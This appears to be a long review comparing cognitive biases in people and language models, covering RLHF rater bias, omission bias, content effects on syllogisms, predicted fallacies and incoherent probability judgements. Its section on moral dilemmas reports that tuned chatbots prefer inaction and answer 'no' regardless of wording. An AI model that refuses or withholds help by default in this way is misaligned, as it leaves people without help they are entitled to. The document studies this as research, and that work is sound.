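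$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying both sides by four gives $0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, which contradicts the second choice.

Itzhak and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose the smaller prize once that prize was certain. The original GPT-3 scored 0, while two later versions with instruction tuning scored 0.24 and 0.67. Tuning also raised the score of the open model Mistral from 0.03 to 0.29. Results were mixed for the *decoy effect*, in which adding an inferior third option changes the choice between the first two.

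A model that scores 0 doesn't necessarily reason well, because a model that ignores the probabilities also scores 0. The researchers also scored the tuned models on their written answers, but scored the untuned models on whichever possible answer the model gave the highest probability. Some of the apparent increase in bias may therefore be an improvement in the ability to understand and answer the question.

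Many developers then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns scores that predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. A standard formula for the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\beta$ is how reliably raters pick the higher-scoring answer. Suppose three-quarters of raters favour a cautious answer over an equally good bold one. With $\beta$ set to 1, the cautious answer's score will be higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Collecting more ratings would not remove that advantage, because the raters' error is bias and not noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that chatbots may reproduce or amplify such biases, and proposes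 adjusting $\beta$ so that comparisons likely to involve bias count for less.

Moral dilemmas provide some evidence that chatbot training adds biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans, and with 474 and 491 people in two further studies. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, people often show *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting, and the chatbots showed it more strongly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time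 when it meant carrying on as before.

The chatbots also tended to answer "no" however a question was worded. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who would stay on the call should answer no to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and yes to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Omission bias alone would produce those two answers, but the chatbots often said no to both. In dilemmas adapted from the forum site Reddit, the gap between yes and no wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four chatbots.

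Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. If the model had simply absorbed omission bias from human text, the pretrained version should have shown it too. But the comparison covers only one model family, and a pretrained model may again seem unbiased because it answers poorly.

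Not all chatbots strongly prefer inaction, either. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini advised pulling the lever in 99.2 per cent of 1,000 requests, compared with 41.5 per cent for GPT-4o.

Members of the group that had implicated instruction tuning later found a larger role for pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models tuned on the same instruction data. On a measure of how clearly each grouping separated the models,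 with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so even the groups based on pretraining overlapped a great deal. The pattern was the same for two other pretrained models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

Both sets of results make sense if pretraining creates tendencies that later training brings out. The main experiment did not test RLHF, so it leaves open how much human ratings contribute. It also does not show that models copy their biases from text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data.

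### Limits of computation

Some researchers explain human biases as the result of calculating with limited resources. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) asked whether similar biases would appear in a model that had never seen human writing. They trained a small model on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50, the kind of calculation used to find a gamble's expected value. In one version of the training data, probabilities and amounts of money occurred about as often as they do in everyday life, where small payments far outnumber large ones.

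The researchers then examined the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which it represents each input. The embeddings for probabilities roughly followed a curve from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $w(p)$ is the weight a person gives to a probability $p$, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion. The $\gamma$ that best fit the model was 0.58, which makes a 1 per cent chance count as about 6 per cent. Estimates for people include 0.61 and 0.69. The model's embeddings for money also suggested loss aversion, with a $\lambda$ of 1.4, compared with a typical 2.25 for people. Versions of the model trained on evenly spread numbers showed fewer of these distortions.

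This is good evidence that human-like distortions can arise without human examples to copy. But the frequencies came from English phrases about probability and from British bank accounts, so the training included some information about people. Zhu and colleagues then used the model's embeddings to predict people's choices, after fitting a regression to choices of the same kind. The embeddings explained 70.8 per cent of the variation in one large set, compared with 51.5 per cent for prospect theory. They are useful for predicting people's choices, but the model made no choices itself, so the result does not show that it would choose as people do.

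Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, propose a mechanism for anchoring that language models and people share. Most language models process text in order, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In a four-token text where every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08 units of attention in each layer, and the last receives 0.25. Wu and colleagues argue that anchoring and extra weight for early information are therefore unavoidable, and that people have a similar constraint because working memory also handles information in sequence.

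Their proof about early information assumes that position affects a model's output, and shows only that reordering a text must sometimes change the answer. The same would be true of a model that gave extra weight to the latest information.

The researchers also tested 289 people and found stronger anchoring when the anchor came before the background information than when it came after. They report an effect size of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their published means and standard deviations imply about 0.79. Little of the prediction comes from language models. The part of the formula fitted to them comes to about 0.05, and it reaches the predicted range only when multiplied by a constant of 7 to 11, which is based on earlier human studies. A shared mechanism remains a hypothesis.

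### Models as amplifiers

Yechiam and Tarabeih regard the models' biases as shallow copying. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that human biases are deeply embedded in models. They argue that training a model to match human preferences teaches it to give the unbiased answer when asked directly but leaves the underlying association in place. They cite models that described African Americans positively but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than speakers of standard English who said the same thing.

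Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that models do more than mirror their training data. Model biases are often larger than human ones, and some seem to have no source in the data. In one experiment they cite, models developed biases towards invented social groups whose members were equally good candidates. They conclude that cleaner data would help but would probably not be enough.

The invented groups are the better evidence, since a model cannot have copied an opinion about a group that did not exist. Copying can more easily explain exaggeration. If 60 per cent of people choose an option and a model always gives the most common human answer, it will choose that option every time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases grow with each generation of models, but this varies by task. Newer models have largely stopped making the classic reasoning errors, but *Behavioral Economics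 of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to questions about preferences become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced.

### Telling copying from a common mechanism

The clearest test would control the text a model is trained on. Researchers could train three otherwise identical models, one on text in which people show a bias, one on text in which they show the reverse bias, and one on text in which they show neither. A bias copied from the text should change with the text, while one that comes from how models process information should appear in all three models. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic model is a small step towards the third condition. For commercial models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to give researchers saved copies from each stage of training, which would show when a bias first appears.

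If a bias has the same cause in people and models, the same changes should also affect it in both. In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, with 175 people, the order of information mattered more when participants had to remember a six-digit number than a two-digit one. To show that a model's bias has the same cause, researchers would need to restrict the model's working memory in a comparable way and find a similar increase in the effect of order.

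Looking inside models can help show where their biases come from, though the results are easy to misread. Huang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity linked to several biases, and suppressing those patterns reduced biased responses by 26 to 32 per cent. The patterns in a Llama model and a Qwen model were almost unrelated, but the two models may still work in the same way, because separately trained networks can represent the same thing with different sets of numbers.

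The cause of a model's bias matters because it affects which remedies might work. If people anchor because their memory is overloaded, giving them notes or more time should help. The same remedy might help a model with a similar limit, but a model that has learned to imitate anchored answers may need different training data. The cause also affects whether models can stand in for people in psychology experiments, as some researchers have proposed. A model that copies published results could reproduce a well-known effect and still fail to predict what people will do in a new experiment.

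## Errors in logic: believable conclusions and predictable fallacies

Logic allows a stricter comparison than anchoring or framing. A single answer can be plainly wrong, and psychologists can sometimes say in advance which wrong answer people will give. A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are in fact false. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

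| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. |
| Unbelievable conclusion | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, and neither is valid. Roses are flowers, but that doesn't follow from the premises, since grass needs water too. Many people accept the argument about roses and reject the one about mice. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, meaning that people reason better when the logical answer agrees with what they already believe than when it conflicts.

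### People and early models on the same problems

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models the same newly written problems. They released a first version in 2022 and collected the human data in 2023. Their main comparison covered five models, including Google's Chinchilla and PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A first group of 625 people in the United Kingdom each answered only one problem from each of three tasks, so nobody could learn from earlier problems of the same kind.

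The easiest task asked what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas". The correct inference is that seas are smaller than puddles, even though this is false. People and models both did well, and the researchers found no significant content effect on accuracy in either.

Syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. People tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its logic, but paid more attention to whether the conclusion followed when it was unbelievable. Three of the models showed the same pattern, while Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model did not. Lampinen and colleagues cite a similar human result from a 1983 experiment, in which people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

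Syllogisms that people often got wrong were also harder for the models, even among problems with the same combination of validity and believability. The models were less confident on syllogisms that people took longer to answer, though this link only just reached statistical significance.

The third task was the Wason selection task, in which most people fail to pick the two cards that could break a rule. Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two of the four cards. There are six possible pairs, so a random guess is right one time in six, and people overall did not do significantly better than that. Offering a second group of 360 people a £0.50 bonus for the right answer made no significant difference. The slowest 15 per cent of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only when the rule described a realistic situation. The models generally did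 better than people. They also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although this difference was statistically significant in only three of the five models.

But people and models made different mistakes on this task. People typically made the well-known error of choosing the two cards the rule mentions, such as D and 3. They also chose both letters or both numbers surprisingly often. Models made these errors less often, but they more often paired a number with the irrelevant letter, the one the rule does not mention. A researcher who looked only at whether realistic rules improved performance would have concluded that models handle the task as people do.

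Even this difference depends partly on how the researchers scored the models. They took the answer whose probability rose most when the question was included, rather than the most probable answer, to correct for some phrases being common in any text. Without this correction, the models' errors looked more like human errors in some cases. The people also clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, whereas a model had to give both cards at once.

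Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for content effects in models. Models may copy the poor inferences in human writing, or they may rely on plausibility because it usually helps. Most of the text they learn to predict describes believable things, just as most situations people reason about are familiar. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Newer models and a misleading measure of belief bias

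By late 2025, the best models showed almost none of the effect on simple syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 arguments, made from 40 originals by replacing the meaningful words with nonsense, switching the order of the premises, or both. Six models, including the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

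The study measures belief bias as

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy when belief and logic agree} - \text{accuracy when they conflict}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 per cent of the agreeing items right and 98.6 per cent of the conflicting ones, for a $\Delta$ of 1.4 percentage points. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive $\Delta$, and the average was 10.8 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, had one of the largest.

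That last result probably reflects unbalanced test items rather than belief bias. Poddar and colleagues classed every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, which skewed the mix of valid and invalid arguments. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing items are invalid, while 58 of the 78 conflicting items are valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore appear to have a very large belief bias.

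| | Valid arguments accepted | Accuracy, belief and logic agree | Accuracy, belief and logic conflict | $\Delta$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 42.8% | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |
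| Always answering "invalid" | 0% | 78.0% | 25.6% | +52.4 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected almost every invalid argument but also more than half of the valid ones. If it had done so without regard to content, its $\Delta$ would have been about +30, slightly above its actual score of +28. Rejecting too many arguments also explains most of Llama's score, while Gemma's negative score comes largely from accepting too many. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gives only about +2, so most of its +12.5 is probably a content effect. A better measure would compare how often a model accepts believable and unbelievable conclusions, separately for invalid and valid arguments.

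The best models tested by Poddar and colleagues ignored believability, as the instructions required. Their answers matched the believability labels about 52 per cent of the time, and a perfect logician would match those labels on 82 of the 160 items, or 51 per cent. Poddar and colleagues also conclude from the 52 per cent figure that these models struggle to judge plausibility, but they had asked the models about validity.

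Weaker models still need help. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition for research teams, called for systems that judge syllogisms accurately whatever their content. The scoring formula, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) sets out, penalises any content effect (CE):

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

If accuracy and content effect are both measured in percentage points, a system that is 95 per cent accurate scores 95 with no content effect, 56 with a one-point effect and 34 with a five-point effect. The score drops fastest when the effect is close to zero. On a test of a few hundred items, chance alone could produce a one-point effect, so the formula can give two equally good systems very different scores.

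One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), keeps content out of the final judgement. The system translates each sentence into a logical formula, and the theorem prover Prover9 then decides whether the conclusion follows. Prover9 uses only the logical form of the formulas, so any remaining content effect must come from the translation.

Asking an ordinary language model to reason step by step is less reliable. Lampinen and colleagues found that this sometimes made large models rely more on logic, especially when the prompt included worked examples of the right kind of reasoning. But *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step answers often had the same belief bias as direct ones, with what looked like a logical argument leading to the plausible answer. This happened even though the prompt told the models to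 ignore whether the statements were realistic.

Studies of models' internals suggest why. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kim and colleagues found that language models learn a way of reasoning that does not depend on content, but that it is entangled with their knowledge of the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) reports that the relation between a model's internal representations of validity and plausibility predicts the size of its content effects. Separating the two representations reduced these effects and made the model more accurate. Both findings fit the distinction between competence and performance, because the models have some ability to reason by form alone but their beliefs interfere when they use it.

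### A theory that predicts the wrong answer

Content effects can be used to predict when people are likely to go wrong. The *Erotetic Theory of Reason* also predicts which false conclusion they will draw. The philosopher Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas published an early version in 2013. According to the theory, people treat incoming information as raising a question ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") and accept the first answer that seems to settle it. This usually works, but it sometimes leads them to discard a possibility too early.

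*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) illustrates the theory with a hand of cards. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or else at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. Asked what follows, most people in several studies concluded that there must be a queen.

The theory explains this answer in three steps:

1. The first premise raises a question with two possible answers: "ace and queen" or "king and jack".
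2. The second premise, "ace", arrives as a reply to that question. People keep whichever possibility best matches it and drop the other. "Ace and queen" contains an ace and "king and jack" does not, so only "ace and queen" survives.
3. People read off what the surviving possibility contains, which includes a queen.

In the theory's formal version, people keep the alternatives that share the most simple statements with the new information:

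$$\text{keep the } \gamma \in \Gamma \text{ for which } |\gamma \cap \Delta| \text{ is largest}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the set of alternatives, $\gamma$ is any one of them, and $\Delta$ is the set of simple statements in the new premise. "Ace and queen" shares one statement with "ace", and "king and jack" shares none.

The mistake is in the second step. The phrase "at least a king and a jack" in the first premise allows an ace as well. A hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen satisfies both premises.

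| Predicted answer | Valid answer |
|---|---|
| There is a queen. | There is an ace, and there is either a queen or both a king and a jack. |

According to the theory, people can avoid the error by asking a further question before accepting an answer. Suppose someone asks whether each possibility includes an ace. "King and jack" then splits into "king, jack and ace" and "king and jack but no ace". The second premise now matches "ace and queen" and "king, jack and ace" equally well, so the reasoner keeps both. Since only one of them contains a queen, the reasoner no longer draws the false conclusion.

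The same procedure also produces correct answers. For example, the premise "if there is an ace, there is a king" raises two possibilities, "ace and king" and "no ace". A second premise, "there is an ace", leaves only "ace and king", so it is valid to conclude that there is a king. No further question would change this conclusion, which makes it what Koralus calls an *erotetic equilibrium*. The theory includes a proof that such conclusions meet the norms of logic. On this view, people make bad inferences when they stop asking questions too soon.

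The theory also predicts that people will make fewer errors if they hear "there is an ace" first, even though the order of the premises makes no difference in logic. They then have only one possibility in mind when they hear the second premise, so they have nothing to discard. They can combine the ace with each half of the new premise to get "ace and queen" or "ace, king and jack". Koralus and Wang-Maścianica cite experiments in which people did make fewer errors in this order.

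### Generating fallacies by computer

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested the theory on three OpenAI models with 61 problems, most of them from Koralus's 2022 book about it. GPT-3 gave the predicted fallacy on 18 per cent of the problems and GPT-4 on 34 per cent, although GPT-4 also gave more correct answers (64 per cent, against 56 per cent for GPT-3). They suggested that a model trained to imitate good human reasoning might also learn to make human errors, since both come from the same process according to the theory. But the problem set was small, and many of the problems were classics that could have been in the training data.

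*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both weaknesses by generating new problems automatically. The researchers used PyETR, a program that works out what the Erotetic Theory predicts for any set of premises. Their software started from simple argument patterns, made random changes such as adding or negating a statement, and combined the results. It kept a problem only if the theory predicted a single definite conclusion and that conclusion was a fallacy. The researchers removed 17 of the first 400 problems for failing these conditions, which left 383.

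They then gave each problem one of 12 invented settings. In one, an alchemist has learned that either cosmic dust transmutes things and vital mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The dust turns out to grant immortality. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that the mercury affects spirits. In the prompt for each problem, they asked what follows and said that possibly nothing does.

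Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each answer into logical notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether the theory predicted it. Richardson and colleagues counted an invalid answer as a human-like fallacy if the theory predicted it.

They tested 38 models and measured capability mainly by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. On average, 40.6 per cent of a model's answers were logically correct, ranging from 18.6 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the rating (rank correlation $\rho = -0.04$, on a scale from −1 to 1).

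The share of errors that the theory predicted did rise with the rating ($\rho = 0.360$, $p = 0.0265$), but the link is modest, with one ranking accounting for about 13 per cent of the variation in the other. A model's errors can also be more human-like without the model being less accurate. For example, two models might each get 200 problems wrong, with 40 of the first model's errors matching the theory and 80 of the second's. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and how often it committed the predicted fallacies overall, so the study does not show that higher-rated models commit more of them.

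The number of fallacies varied widely between models. The published percentages and test statistics imply that GPT-4.5 committed about 25, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 110 and Mistral Small about 139. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini committed only two. This is a result from one model, but it suggests that systems trained to reason at length may largely avoid these errors, even on problems designed to cause them.

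The flat accuracy seems to conflict with Poddar and colleagues' finding that models with better Chatbot Arena rankings were much more accurate on syllogisms. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Poddar and colleagues asked models whether a given conclusion followed, while Richardson and colleagues asked them to produce one, and Koralus and Wang-Maścianica had found that GPT-4 produced more fallacies than it endorsed (34 against 20 per cent). Every problem in the generated set was also meant to elicit a fallacy. And because any statement that followed from the premises counted as correct, a model could do well by cautiously repeating a premise, though such answers don't win votes on Chatbot Arena.

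### Reversing the premises

Richardson and colleagues also presented the premises in reverse order. Depending on the model, 20 to 88 per cent of the fallacies then became correct answers, including half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's. The drop in fallacies was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models.

This matches the effect in people, but the percentages probably overstate it. A model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so some fallacies would turn into correct answers even with the premises in their original order. Reversing the premises could also cause fallacies on problems that a model had first answered correctly. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would also need to ask each question twice in the original order and compare the total number of fallacies each time.

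The order of the premises has very little effect on the best models' answers to simple syllogisms. In Poddar and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to all four versions of an argument, two of which had their premises switched, 99 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only 52 per cent of the time.

### Do matching errors mean matching reasoning?

Very different procedures can produce the same wrong answer, so a model whose errors fit a theory of human reasoning may not reason as people do. For example, a program could find the half of an "either/or" sentence that shares a word with the next sentence, then repeat the rest of that half. Given the card problem, it would answer "queen" and get a perfect score for human-likeness on that problem, without having raised a question or considered what else the hand might contain.

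The match does not show which theory of human reasoning is right. The older theory of *mental models* says that people imagine a few situations in which the premises are true and draw conclusions from them. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the two theories make matching predictions on deduction tasks. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) used a computer version of mental models theory to analyse Google's PaLM 2 models. A set of errors that fits both theories can't prove that a machine follows either one.

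The rise in the share of predicted errors could also come from how the problems were selected. The software kept only problems for which the theory predicts one definite conclusion. A weak model that produces muddled conclusions will seldom match the prediction, even by chance, while a stronger model that states a clear conclusion will match it more often. This is only a possibility, but the study would need an estimate of how often errors match by chance to rule it out. The study also took its human answers from the theory rather than from participants, so the 383 problems have no human baseline.

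A defender of the comparison can reply that the theory predicted the errors and also predicted that reversing the premises or raising further questions would reduce them. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report preliminary evidence that prompts encouraging models to consider such questions do reduce the errors. Someone could invent a word-matching shortcut to explain each result afterwards, but a theory that predicts all three in advance deserves more credit.

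The reply is somewhat persuasive, but neither extra prediction is specific enough. Language models process text in sequence, so the order of premises could affect them for reasons unrelated to questions. Encouraging a reasoner to consider more possibilities should help on almost any theory. Richardson and colleagues claim only that the errors overlap, whatever the mechanism, and their evidence supports no more than that.

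A sharper test would check whether a model has discarded a possibility. If it concludes that there is a queen because it has dropped "king and jack", it should also deny that the hand could contain an ace, a king and a jack but no queen. The word-matching program does not predict this denial. Researchers could ask people and models whether such a hand is possible, or look inside a model to see whether its representation of the king and jack fades once it reads the second premise.

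Comparisons across many tasks also suggest that models' answers still differ considerably from people's. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments, mostly on everyday reasoning such as judging blame or guessing what someone believes. They measured fit by $R^2$, the squared correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer. On text-only experiments, the best models reached 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample. Newer and larger models fitted people better. On syllogisms, where people often make logical errors, the best models have instead become less like people because they get the answers right.

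## Probability judgements that contradict each other

Unlike the validity of a syllogism, a forecast that petrol prices have a 70 per cent chance of rising by 2030 cannot be checked yet. It can still contradict the same person's other forecasts. If the person also gives prices a 50 per cent chance of not rising by then, the two probabilities add up to 120 per cent, so at least one must be wrong.

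Probability judgements are *coherent* if, taken together, they obey the rules of probability theory. Researchers measure incoherence with identities, which are equations that every coherent set of probabilities satisfies. One identity holds for any two events A and B:

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

A researcher asks for the four probabilities separately and puts the answers into the equation. Any result other than zero measures the inconsistency, even if nobody knows how likely A and B really are.

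### How random errors produce a bias

Noise might seem to do no more than scatter people's estimates around the right answer. But Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, showed that random errors of memory can also shift the average. In their model, a person estimates how often it rains by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones, but misreads each memory with probability $d$. If a share $P$ of the days were rainy, the person correctly counts $(1-d)P$ of them as rainy and wrongly adds $d(1-P)$ of the dry ones. The expected estimate is therefore

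$$(1-d)P + d(1-P) = (1-2d)P + d$$

This pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent. A rare event has few instances to overlook and many non-instances to mistakenly count as instances, so on average people overestimate how often it happens. For the opposite reason, on average they underestimate how often a common event happens.

With $d = 0.1$, the expected estimate is $0.8P + 0.1$:

| | Without errors | Expected estimate |
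|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| B and not A | 0.2 | 0.26 |

Four of the five estimates are off, yet the identity above still averages zero, since 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. Probability theory also requires that $P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$, but here the estimates give 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10. Each estimate includes an extra $d$. The first identity adds two terms and subtracts two, so the extra amounts cancel. The second adds two and subtracts only one, which leaves one $d$.

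Costello and Watts tested eight identities on 66 students in Dublin, who judged on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland.

| Identities | Predicted average | Observed averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms | 0 | −3.9 and 3.8 |
| Four with one extra added term | $d$ | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| Two with two extra added terms | $2d$ | 48.7 and 52.7 |

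The model fits the results well, especially the doubling in the last row. Costello and Watts conclude that people follow probability theory apart from noise, because rules of thumb would not be expected to produce errors that cancel so closely. They emphasise that the two balanced identities together average −0.01, but this average combines two small deviations in opposite directions. A later version of the model accounts for such deviations by adding extra noise to judgements about combined events.

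The results imply that $d$ is about 0.25, so people would be misreading one memory in four. The expected estimate would then be halfway between $P$ and 50 per cent. Any other process that moved answers halfway towards 50 per cent would produce the same averages. Someone who knew nothing about the weather or probability theory could also satisfy the balanced identities by answering 50 per cent to every question. The data are therefore strong evidence that answers are pulled towards the middle, but much weaker evidence that faulty memory is the cause.

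Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy. When "A and B" is almost as likely as A alone, random errors will often make the estimate for "A and B" higher than the estimate for A. In the basic model this happens at most half the time, so noise cannot by itself explain the 85 per cent error rate in the original Linda experiment. Costello and Watts argue that features of that task inflated the rate, and that better-controlled studies find rates between 10 and 50 per cent. Students whose answers implied a higher $d$ committed the fallacy more often (correlation 0.57), but part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who gives high estimates for "A and B", for whatever reason, will score higher on both measures.

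### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull as a sensible precaution. They propose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. Someone who has visited a café once and found it full should not conclude that it is always full. A cautious reasoner starts with a prior belief about what probabilities are plausible and adjusts it as cases come in. If $S$ of $N$ cases are positive, the estimate is

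$$\frac{S + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior belief. The effect is the same as adding $\beta$ imaginary positive cases and $\beta$ negative ones. With $\beta = 1$, one full café out of one gives an estimate of 2/3.

The expected estimate is $\frac{N}{N+2\beta}P + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$, which equals the noise model's formula when $d = \beta/(N + 2\beta)$. A person with $\beta = 1$ who considers eight cases gives the same average answers as the person with $d = 0.1$ in the table above. With the same $\beta$, the Dublin students' $d$ of 0.25 corresponds to two cases. The two theories agree on the averages, but in the noise model the incoherence comes from misreading, while in the Bayesian sampler it is a side effect of a method whose estimates are more accurate, on average, than raw counts from a small sample.

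Zhu, Sanborn and Chater used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy, to tell the theories apart. In the noise model, a person divides the number of days they remember as both frosty and icy by the number they remember as frosty, so misreadings affect both numbers. In the sampler model, a person estimates a conditional probability in the same way as any other probability. For four identities with conditional probabilities, the noise model predicts an average of zero, whereas the sampler predicts positive results for two rare events that usually occur together and negative results for two common ones.

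Fifty-nine students judged a rare pair of weather descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and a common pair, "normal" and "typical". Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 students, while the noise model best fitted those of 18. But the words in each pair are near-synonyms, which people may interpret unusually. With less closely related weather descriptions, the same identities were mostly near zero, and the sampler best fitted 52 of 84 people. When the researchers fitted the full spread of each person's answers, the sampler did better only if people were assumed to consider few cases.

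### The same identities in language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied eight such identities to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, technology and the economy, such as whether Greece would have left the European Union by 2025. The models judged each event and each combination in a separate prompt.

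As in humans, the deviations grew with the number of extra added terms in the identity. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones from the same developer, but none was fully coherent.

The researchers also asked each question five times, with the models set to vary their answers. As with people, answers varied most when their average was near 50 per cent and least when it was near 0 or 100. The Bayesian sampler predicts this inverted U, because the variance of its estimates is

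$$\frac{N}{(N+2\beta)^2}\,P(1-P)$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points when $P$ is 0.5 and about 8 when $P$ is 0.1. The original noise model, in which a person searches all of memory each time, predicts the same variance for every event. A version in which people search only a sample of their memories also produces the inverted U.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict the next word amounts to a form of Bayesian inference, which would give models and people similar errors for similar reasons. The inverted U is weak evidence for this, because answers on any scale with two ends have little room to vary when their average is close to one end. Zhu and Griffiths present the link as a conjecture, and all four of their models learned by predicting the next word, so they had no models trained another way for comparison.

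The variance test may also be of little use on newer systems. In the COGGYM comparison, whose models date from April 2024 to April 2026, Wu and colleagues found that each model gave nearly the same answer every time it was asked a question, so they had to ask the models to describe a spread of answers instead.

### What newer models do

A test from October 2026 found that the best models are close to coherent on a harder identity. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which says that a direct estimate must match one built up from separate cases:

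$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

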